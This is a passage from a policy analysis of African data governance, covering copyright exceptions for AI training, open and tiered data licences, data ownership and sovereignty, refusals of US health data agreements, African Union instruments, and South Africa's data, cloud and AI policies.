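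The bill also doesn't mention generative AI, according to *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark But Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026), an article by Adams & Adams, a law firm that represented a friend of the court in the case. Judges would have to decide whether training a model is fair. The majority praised fair use for its flexibility and for protecting new work that builds on old work, and this helps developers. But its reasoning on textbooks could hurt them, because a company that trains on an archive without paying may damage a market in which the owner sells licences. The flexible exceptions that Schönwetter recommended in Geneva have therefore passed a constitutional test, but developers cannot yet rely on them.

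### Training a speech model on radio broadcasts

Suppose a university laboratory in Durban wants to build speech recognition for isiZulu. It obtains 1,000 hours of radio phone-in programmes, copies them to its servers, cuts them into short clips and pays people to transcribe them. Several rights apply to the same material.

| Material | Protection | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned on air | none under copyright | nobody |
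| The recorded broadcasts | copyright | the broadcaster |
| Songs and scripted drama | copyright and performers' rights | composers, writers, performers, record companies |
| Callers' names, opinions and recognisable voices | data protection law | the callers |
| A traditional story told by a guest | traditional knowledge rules, where they exist | the community |
| The finished set of clips and transcripts | copyright if the selection is original, trade secrecy if it stays closed | the laboratory |

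At present the laboratory would need the broadcaster's permission or have to argue that its copying counts as fair dealing for research, which would be risky for 1,000 hours of complete programmes. Under the bill it could argue fair use. Its case would be stronger if it did the work for research and the model did not replace the programmes, and weaker if it sold the model while the broadcaster was selling training licences to others. It could avoid most of the music claims by cutting out the songs.

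Even with the broadcaster's permission, the laboratory needs a legal ground, such as consent, to process the callers' personal information. Removing names might not make the recordings anonymous, because people can recognise a voice. A copyright exception also doesn't oblige the broadcaster to give the laboratory access to a password-protected archive. De Beer notes that technical locks can control access even to material that nobody owns.

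None of these rules gives speakers of the language that makes the model possible a collective right in ordinary speech, and only the traditional story might give their community bargaining power.

### Openness and the richest firms

The laboratory could publish its clips and transcripts under a standard open licence. As with open government data, a large American company could then use them as freely as a start-up in Durban. This remains the strongest objection to Schönwetter's preference for openness. His colleague de Beer warned in 2016 that people who already have money and skills may use open data in "self-interested and exploitative ways".

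Rizk and Schonwetter write that regulation will "arguably" need to include models that promote openness, such as open data. They call for equitable access but don't explain how a licence or a law would achieve it. Closing the data would not obviously help either, because large companies can record their own speakers or buy an archive, which start-ups often can't afford to do.

In the CIPIT brief, Cynthia Nzuki objects that standard open licences ignore differences in infrastructure and don't adequately provide for sharing benefits, so African data owners lose out to global technology companies. Nzuki wants Indigenous communities to keep authority over their knowledge when developers use it in AI, with prior informed consent, payment for commercial use and continuing oversight. For African datasets in general, Nzuki recommends tiered licences, whose terms vary with the use and its effect on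 development. One example in the brief is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino discussed in a 2025 article. It builds on the structure of standard open licences but takes account of unequal capacity and lets dataset owners share in the benefits. Under a tiered licence, the Durban laboratory might let the start-up use its recordings for free and require the American company to pay or to fund more transcription.

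Strathmore is a partner in Open AIR, and CIPIT, like Schönwetter, supports copyright exceptions for AI, citing a 2024 book chapter he wrote with Caroline Ncube, Desmond Oriakhogba and Isaac Rutenberg. But CIPIT and Schönwetter differ over how much control a data holder should keep after publication. The definition of openness that Willmers and colleagues cited in 2015 requires a licence to be free of charge, to allow use for any purpose and not to discriminate between users. A licence that charges only some users does not meet that definition. Such a licence may still be justified if communities would otherwise refuse to share their data, but Schönwetter would have to give up part of his earlier standard to accept it.

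Tiered licences also depend on rights that broad exceptions weaken. If fair use allows a company to copy recordings for training, the company has less reason to pay for a licence to do so. Parliament could limit the exception to non-commercial research, but the start-up would then lose it too. The recent judgment also left questions about contract terms unresolved, according to Adams & Adams, so it is unclear how far a licence could bind a user who has a fair use defence. Rizk and Schönwetter want both wider exceptions and fairer sharing, but do not discuss how the two conflict.

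CIPIT's plan also has a practical gap. The brief gives intellectual property offices, data authorities and cultural institutions the task of coordinating safeguards but doesn't settle who could consent or receive payment on behalf of the millions of people who may speak a language.

### Thaldar's case for private ownership

Much of this argument assumes that somebody holds a right in the data. Donrich Thaldar of the University of KwaZulu-Natal argues that under South African property law, data already has an owner, even when it is personal information. His 2025 article *Ownership of Personal Information?* starts from the rule that a thing can be property if it exists outside the human body, is useful and valuable, and can be controlled by people. A person can own a bottle of seawater but not the water in the oceans. Similarly, someone can own the computer file that records a woman's visit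 to a clinic but not the fact that she went.

A new file has no previous owner, so the first person who controls it and intends to own it becomes its owner, unless a contract provides otherwise. Ownership does not depend on whom the file describes. The person described keeps her privacy rights, which prevail over the owner's rights because they come from a statute, whereas ownership comes from the common law. To license the file to a drug company, the clinic would still have to comply with data protection law.

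South African courts have not settled the point. In 2020 the Johannesburg High Court accepted that the insurer Discovery had a proprietary interest in the health information it collected from members of its rewards programme, but members were free to tell a rival insurer what status they had reached in the programme. In 2023 the same court refused to treat information as property when two businesses demanded leaked digital files back from journalists. Thaldar considers the 2023 judgment wrong and the authority behind it out of date. If he is right, companies gain another way to recover leaked records from the press, which is a drawback for anyone who values openness.

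Parts of Thaldar's account fit Schönwetter's approach well. Both separate property from privacy, and Thaldar's account lets an owner publish data openly. Clear ownership might have helped Kenya's portal, where the agencies that supplied data barely understood what they were licensing. In Thaldar's account, an owner also controls only a particular copy of the data, so a ride-hailing passenger who keeps her own record of her trips can give it to a competing app, much as Discovery's members could share their status.

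The conflict is over who first owns the data. Under Thaldar's rule, the first owner is usually the company whose system records the data, so a platform would own its trip files from the outset. Rizk and Schonwetter regard such concentrated ownership as a cause of concentrated markets. Thaldar's rule also gives communities no claim to data based on their connection to it. Once a company has removed everything that identifies a person from a file, data protection law no longer applies to the file or limits the company's ownership of it.

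Thaldar defends clear ownership of data on economic grounds. He borrows the economist Hernando de Soto's argument that legal title to houses let people use them as security for credit, and expects clear title to data to release its value too. The EU's experience with its database right gives some reason to doubt this, though that was a new right and Thaldar is interpreting existing law. The comparison with housing is also imperfect, because the passengers and farmers whom data describes would usually have no title to borrow against.

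Thaldar accepts that ownership almost always has legal limits. Parliament could therefore adopt his rule and still require a dominant platform to share its data with smaller rivals, as long as the requirement respected privacy and constitutional property rights.

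## Data sovereignty and African policy

Whoever owns a dataset, a government may claim authority over it because someone collected or stored it on national territory. Rizk and Schonwetter take five terms for such claims from UNCTAD's 2021 report on the digital economy:

- data localisation, a requirement to store or process data on servers inside the country;
- cybersovereignty, a state's control over the internet within its borders, including content, infrastructure and services;
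- data sovereignty, a state's control over all data flows within, into and out of its territory, so that its laws apply to the data and it can appropriate the data as it sees fit;
- data protectionism, meaning rules on data flows that favour domestic firms over foreign ones;
- data nationalism, meaning policies that try to make domestic data serve mainly national interests.

If a private clinic in Accra kept its patient records on a server in Ireland, a localisation law would make it move them to Ghana. The government might want that law to win business for Ghanaian hosting companies, which would be protectionism, or to reserve the records for research that benefits Ghanaians, which would be nationalism. It could also claim sovereignty without localisation, by leaving the records in Ireland and insisting that Ghanaian law still governs them. UNCTAD's definition of data sovereignty goes further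 and includes the state's power to appropriate data as well as regulate it. Some writers instead use the term for communities' control of their own data.

### Open data flows and the extraction argument

Rizk and Schonwetter write that governments in poorer countries "need to avoid restricting data flows". Drawing on UNCTAD, they argue that restrictions can make digital services worse or unavailable, discourage foreign investment and add regulatory costs, and that many small firms in these countries sell through foreign platforms. In their discussion of intellectual property, they add, without citing a source, that regulation must address data sovereignty. They don't say how much authority a state should have.

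This advice can be reconciled with their account of extraction and their warning that cross-border flows may strengthen dominant firms if the harm comes from who controls the data rather than where it is stored. Uber could keep its records of every Cairo trip on an Egyptian server and still refuse to show them to a rival. Localisation would raise Uber's costs without reducing its advantage, while competition law could force it to share the data.

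A small state that has promised to let data leave the country has less bargaining power when it wants a platform to share data or pay tax. The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) notes that the various proposals for taxing digital companies all depend on transaction data, which the global platforms are unwilling to share.

Supporters of stricter control can argue that a government able to stop data from leaving can set conditions for its release, such as tax information, access for local firms or a share in the resulting products. It has to set them before the data leaves, because no later law in Accra or Nairobi can reliably make a foreign company delete its copy. Local storage also puts the data within reach of domestic courts. As with the protection governments have given other young industries, guaranteed demand could support data centres and engineers in a country that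 would otherwise buy these services abroad.

A small country acting alone would struggle to get these benefits, since a platform might leave or pass on the cost. Start-ups that rent cheap foreign computing would pay more. If every African state kept its data at home, African companies would find it harder to expand across the continent. Local storage also makes data easier for security agencies to reach, and Rizk and Schönwetter report that fewer than half of Arab countries have a data protection law. Strict control is therefore easiest to defend for narrow categories of sensitive data, especially data the government holds.

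### Refusals of American health agreements

In 2026 several African governments had to decide whether to give the United States access to health records in return for health funding, which it offered through bilateral agreements after dismantling its aid agency, USAID. You, Gao and Xu (2026), in *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa*, report $20 billion in agreements with more than 30 countries since December 2025. They write for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in making American policy look bad. But a short summary of BBC reporting, *Trump's Health Aid Strategy Faces Resistance Across Africa* (2026), gives the same reasons for the three main refusals.

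In April, Ghana refused a proposed five-year agreement that would have required 25 years of citizens' health records. According to Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, ten American entities would have had access without Ghana's prior approval, and the request covered dashboards and data models as well as the records. Zimbabwe had withdrawn in February, objecting that it would hand over biological resources and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. Zambia shelved its agreement in May because Washington had tied it to a minerals deal, so its decision is weak evidence of concern about data.

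Kenya signed an agreement in which the United States pledged about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya roughly $850 million. Schönwetter and colleagues cite *African Business* magazine's finding that payment depended on health data being transferred across the border. Kenya's High Court suspended the agreement after opponents sued, the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May, and a final ruling was due at the end of October.

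Zimbabwe's complaint closely matches the extraction argument, since the country would have supplied the raw material and perhaps paid for the product. The refusals also support the case for state control, because Ghana and Zimbabwe could reject the terms only by keeping the data. Refusing meant giving up the money, and most countries that received an offer may not be able to afford to refuse.

The Ghanaian case, however, is weak support for data localisation. Agence France-Presse reported that the United States also wanted to connect Ghana's national identity database to American systems in real time. American officials could then have read the database even if it had stayed in Accra. Ghana needed the power to refuse access, which a law on server location would not have provided.

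A press release in allAfrica's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) raises the concern that the United States is using health aid to obtain favourable terms on natural resources and sensitive data. Rizk and Schönwetter favour regional bargaining, which would make it easier for each country to refuse such terms. They agree with the economists Ademuyiwa and Adeniran that a single country cannot regulate the digital sector effectively.

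### What the African Union has adopted

Five African Union instruments bear on these questions. They differ in legal force as well as content.

| Instrument | Adopted | Legal effect | Most relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection | 2014 | binds states that ratified it, since 2023 | personal data may leave the Union only for a country with adequate protection, or with the national authority's permission |
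| Data Policy Framework | February 2022 | guidance | open flows within Africa, with localisation only for specified kinds of data |
| Free trade area's intellectual property protocol | February 2023 | not yet fully in force | copyright exceptions for research, protection of trade secrets and traditional knowledge |
| Free trade area's digital trade protocol | February 2024 | binds states that ratify it, once in force | states must allow data transfers and may not demand local servers, with exceptions |
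| Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | guidance | coordinated national AI policies |

The AU Data Policy Framework comes closest to Schönwetter's position. It treats sovereignty as the capacity of African countries to manage their own data and benefit from data flows. It advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of localisation, since many countries lack enough data centres and keeping a duplicate copy costs local companies money. It also points out that data security depends on rules and technology rather than where the server is. Governments that do localise should specify the kind of data, as Nigeria has done for some financial data. IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023) reports a similar reading by the policy analyst Mercy King'ori.

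The document also asserts states' right to prevent outsiders from "unfairly exploiting resources and local markets". A government could quote this passage to support strict data controls, although it could use most of the others to argue for open flows.

The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires states to let data, including personal data, cross borders for digital trade. They may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective or for essential security, if the restriction does not discriminate arbitrarily and goes no further than necessary. Rules about where companies keep their servers must meet a similar test, but states should still encourage local data centres.

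Two limits on this duty matter for the extraction argument. It doesn't cover information that a government holds or processes, so Ghana could refuse to share public health records without breaching it. It also benefits only a "person of a State Party", meaning a business from one member state that trades in another and has substantial operations in a member state. The definition doesn't require African ownership, so the local subsidiary of an American platform might qualify. If it did, the protocol would give the platform a right to move data out of a neighbouring country.

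The AfCFTA's *Compiled Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol* (2025) define an enterprise or platform as African only if people or firms from member states control it and own more than half of it. African content that such firms trade qualifies for preferential treatment. The annexes also propose a voluntary fund for African platforms. This resembles Rizk and Schönwetter's call to support local start-ups, but it rewards ownership alone, and the Egyptian ratings showed that local owners do not always treat workers better.

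Rizk and Schönwetter hardly analyse any of this. They praise the African Union's "significant strides", then list its framework, convention and AI strategy but say little about their provisions. Their discussion of cross-border flows covers European, American, Chinese and OECD policy. It seriously neglects poorer countries' choices, the paper's subject, by leaving out the digital trade protocol that African leaders had adopted six months earlier.

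### The five conclusions and the African texts

Rizk and Schönwetter's first conclusion is that regulation should draw on many disciplines, because data affects almost every development goal. The framework applies this idea by recommending that governments coordinate policy across ministries and by naming the regulators a data authority should work with, such as the competition authority on mergers and the financial regulator on mobile payments.

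The free trade area is less integrated, with separate protocols for digital trade, competition, investment and intellectual property. If the digital trade protocol conflicts with one of the others, the other protocol prevails on its own subject. A rule on trade secrets could therefore override a commitment to share data.

The framework was meant to prevent such conflicts. It recommended that the intellectual property negotiators limit copyright in databases to original human selections, exclude personal data from intellectual property rights, and make any right over data subject to competition law. The articles on copyright and undisclosed information in the African Union's *Protocol on Intellectual Property Rights* (2023) contain none of these rules. The protocol requires copyright exceptions for research, including research across several countries, which fits Schönwetter's view. But that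 provision doesn't mention text and data mining, so a start-up that trains a commercial model could not be sure the exceptions would protect it.

The second conclusion is that rules should work together across borders even where national laws differ. As written, the African texts serve this aim well. States would have five years after the digital trade protocol enters into force to align their laws with it, and the framework proposes common criteria for judging whether a country protects personal data adequately.

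Implementation is slower. More than three years after leaders endorsed the framework, officials were still reviewing drafts on cross-border flows, data sharing and open data at a workshop in Addis Ababa, according to Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*. In Biometric Update's *AU protocol on digital trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*, the free trade area's secretary-general, Wamkele Mene, describes the digital trade protocol's effects in the future tense.

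Third, Rizk and Schönwetter want top-down laws to reflect what communities know, while national, regional and global rules are coordinated. The framework recognises collective rights in data and warns that clicking a button beneath a long legal text may not amount to informed consent, especially for people who cannot read it. The intellectual property protocol is more cautious. It requires anyone seeking rights in an invention that uses traditional knowledge to prove prior informed consent, but the proof comes from "the competent authorities" under national law. A state could therefore let officials give consent with little involvement from the community.

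According to the fourth conclusion, regulators should decide when to extend an existing legal category and when to create a new one. Rizk and Schönwetter offer no test for this, and neither does the intellectual property protocol, which allows states to protect emerging technologies through existing rights or special new ones.

The annex on source code gives a more useful example. It keeps the ordinary protection for software but lets a regulator demand the code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for purposes such as preventing fraud or unjustifiable discrimination. A regulator could use this power to examine a biased lending model, which would address Rizk and Schönwetter's worry that trade secrets hide how algorithms work. But the power's value is uncertain because the demand must also be consistent with intellectual property protection.

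The last conclusion combines collaboration among governments, companies and civil society with strong national institutions. African Union bodies readily endorse collaboration, and the AI strategy, for example, recommends it. Institutional capacity is harder to supply. Under the source code annex, a regulator must show that it can manage cybersecurity incidents, and it loses access to the code if it fails to meet its security duties. Countries with the weakest regulators would therefore have the least power to inspect foreign software.

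### Agreement and influence

The working paper appeared in August 2024, after leaders had adopted all five instruments, so it cannot have shaped their main texts. Where the framework and the paper agree on data flows, it is probably because they share a source. Both rely on UNCTAD's 2021 report, and the framework's acknowledgements name two UNCTAD officials as contributors.

Schönwetter's earlier work on trade had a better chance of influencing policy. In 2017 he wrote a working paper on intellectual property and innovation with Caroline Ncube, Jeremy de Beer and Chidi Oguamanam for *Assessing Regional Integration in Africa VIII*. The UN Economic Commission for Africa, the African Union Commission and the African Development Bank published that report while states were negotiating the African Continental Free Trade Area. The same four scholars also wrote a 2019 book chapter about the free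 trade agreement, *A Principled Approach to Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*.

Both came out years before the intellectual property protocol, and ARIA VIII had official sponsors. The protocol's commitments to balance, access to knowledge and African interests also fit the group's approach. This makes influence plausible, but many African governments and scholars had long argued for the same things. Demonstrating influence would require tracing a particular provision to the group's proposals through negotiating records or the negotiators' own accounts.

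Rizk and Schönwetter cited work on the annexes to the AfCFTA intellectual property protocol as a reason for urgent research. Heads of state adopted eight of the annexes in February 2026, according to Adams & Adams' *AU summit adopts eight Annexes to the AfCFTA IP Protocol*. An annex on emerging technologies, the subject closest to Schönwetter's work on AI, is optional under the protocol.

### South Africa's data, cloud and AI policies

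South Africa considered much stricter control over data than the African Union recommends. In April 2021 the communications department published a draft National Policy on Data and Cloud, under which data generated in South Africa would be the property of South Africa, wherever the technology company was based. The draft also proposed a state computing centre and local storage for critical data.

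Critics, including technology companies and lawyers, objected that state ownership could infringe constitutional property rights and deter investment in cloud services. The state's claim was also hard to apply, since it is unclear where data originates when someone in Durban sends a message to London. Start-ups would have gained access only if the state had shared the data it owned, and a government that already practises data lock might have withheld this data too.

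The minister gazetted the final policy on 31 May 2024. It dropped the general ownership claim and limited compulsory local storage to government data that concerns national security and sovereignty. This is close to the selective localisation that the African Union advises and is consistent with Rizk and Schönwetter's preference for open flows. Their paper came out about two months later but doesn't discuss either version. The copyright submissions from Schönwetter's unit went to the trade department, which does not run data or AI policy.

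South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026, and the comment period ran from 10 April to 10 June, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. Sixteen days into that period, Malatsi, the communications minister, announced the draft's withdrawal because it contained fictitious references. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports. The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

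In September, Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. That was months later than the government had first promised, Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public will not see the text until Cabinet approves it for comment, which is not due before March 2027.

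*SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November, officials told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redrafted AI policy. Members of Parliament are now considering a dedicated AI Act, which, unlike a policy, would bind companies directly.

This process falls well short of the community involvement that Rizk and Schönwetter recommend. Public comment after March could still change the policy, but by then officials will have settled its structure without hearing from the workers, language communities and small firms whose data it may affect. Outsiders also cannot judge Schönwetter's influence on the policy, because the government has not released a text to compare with his proposals.
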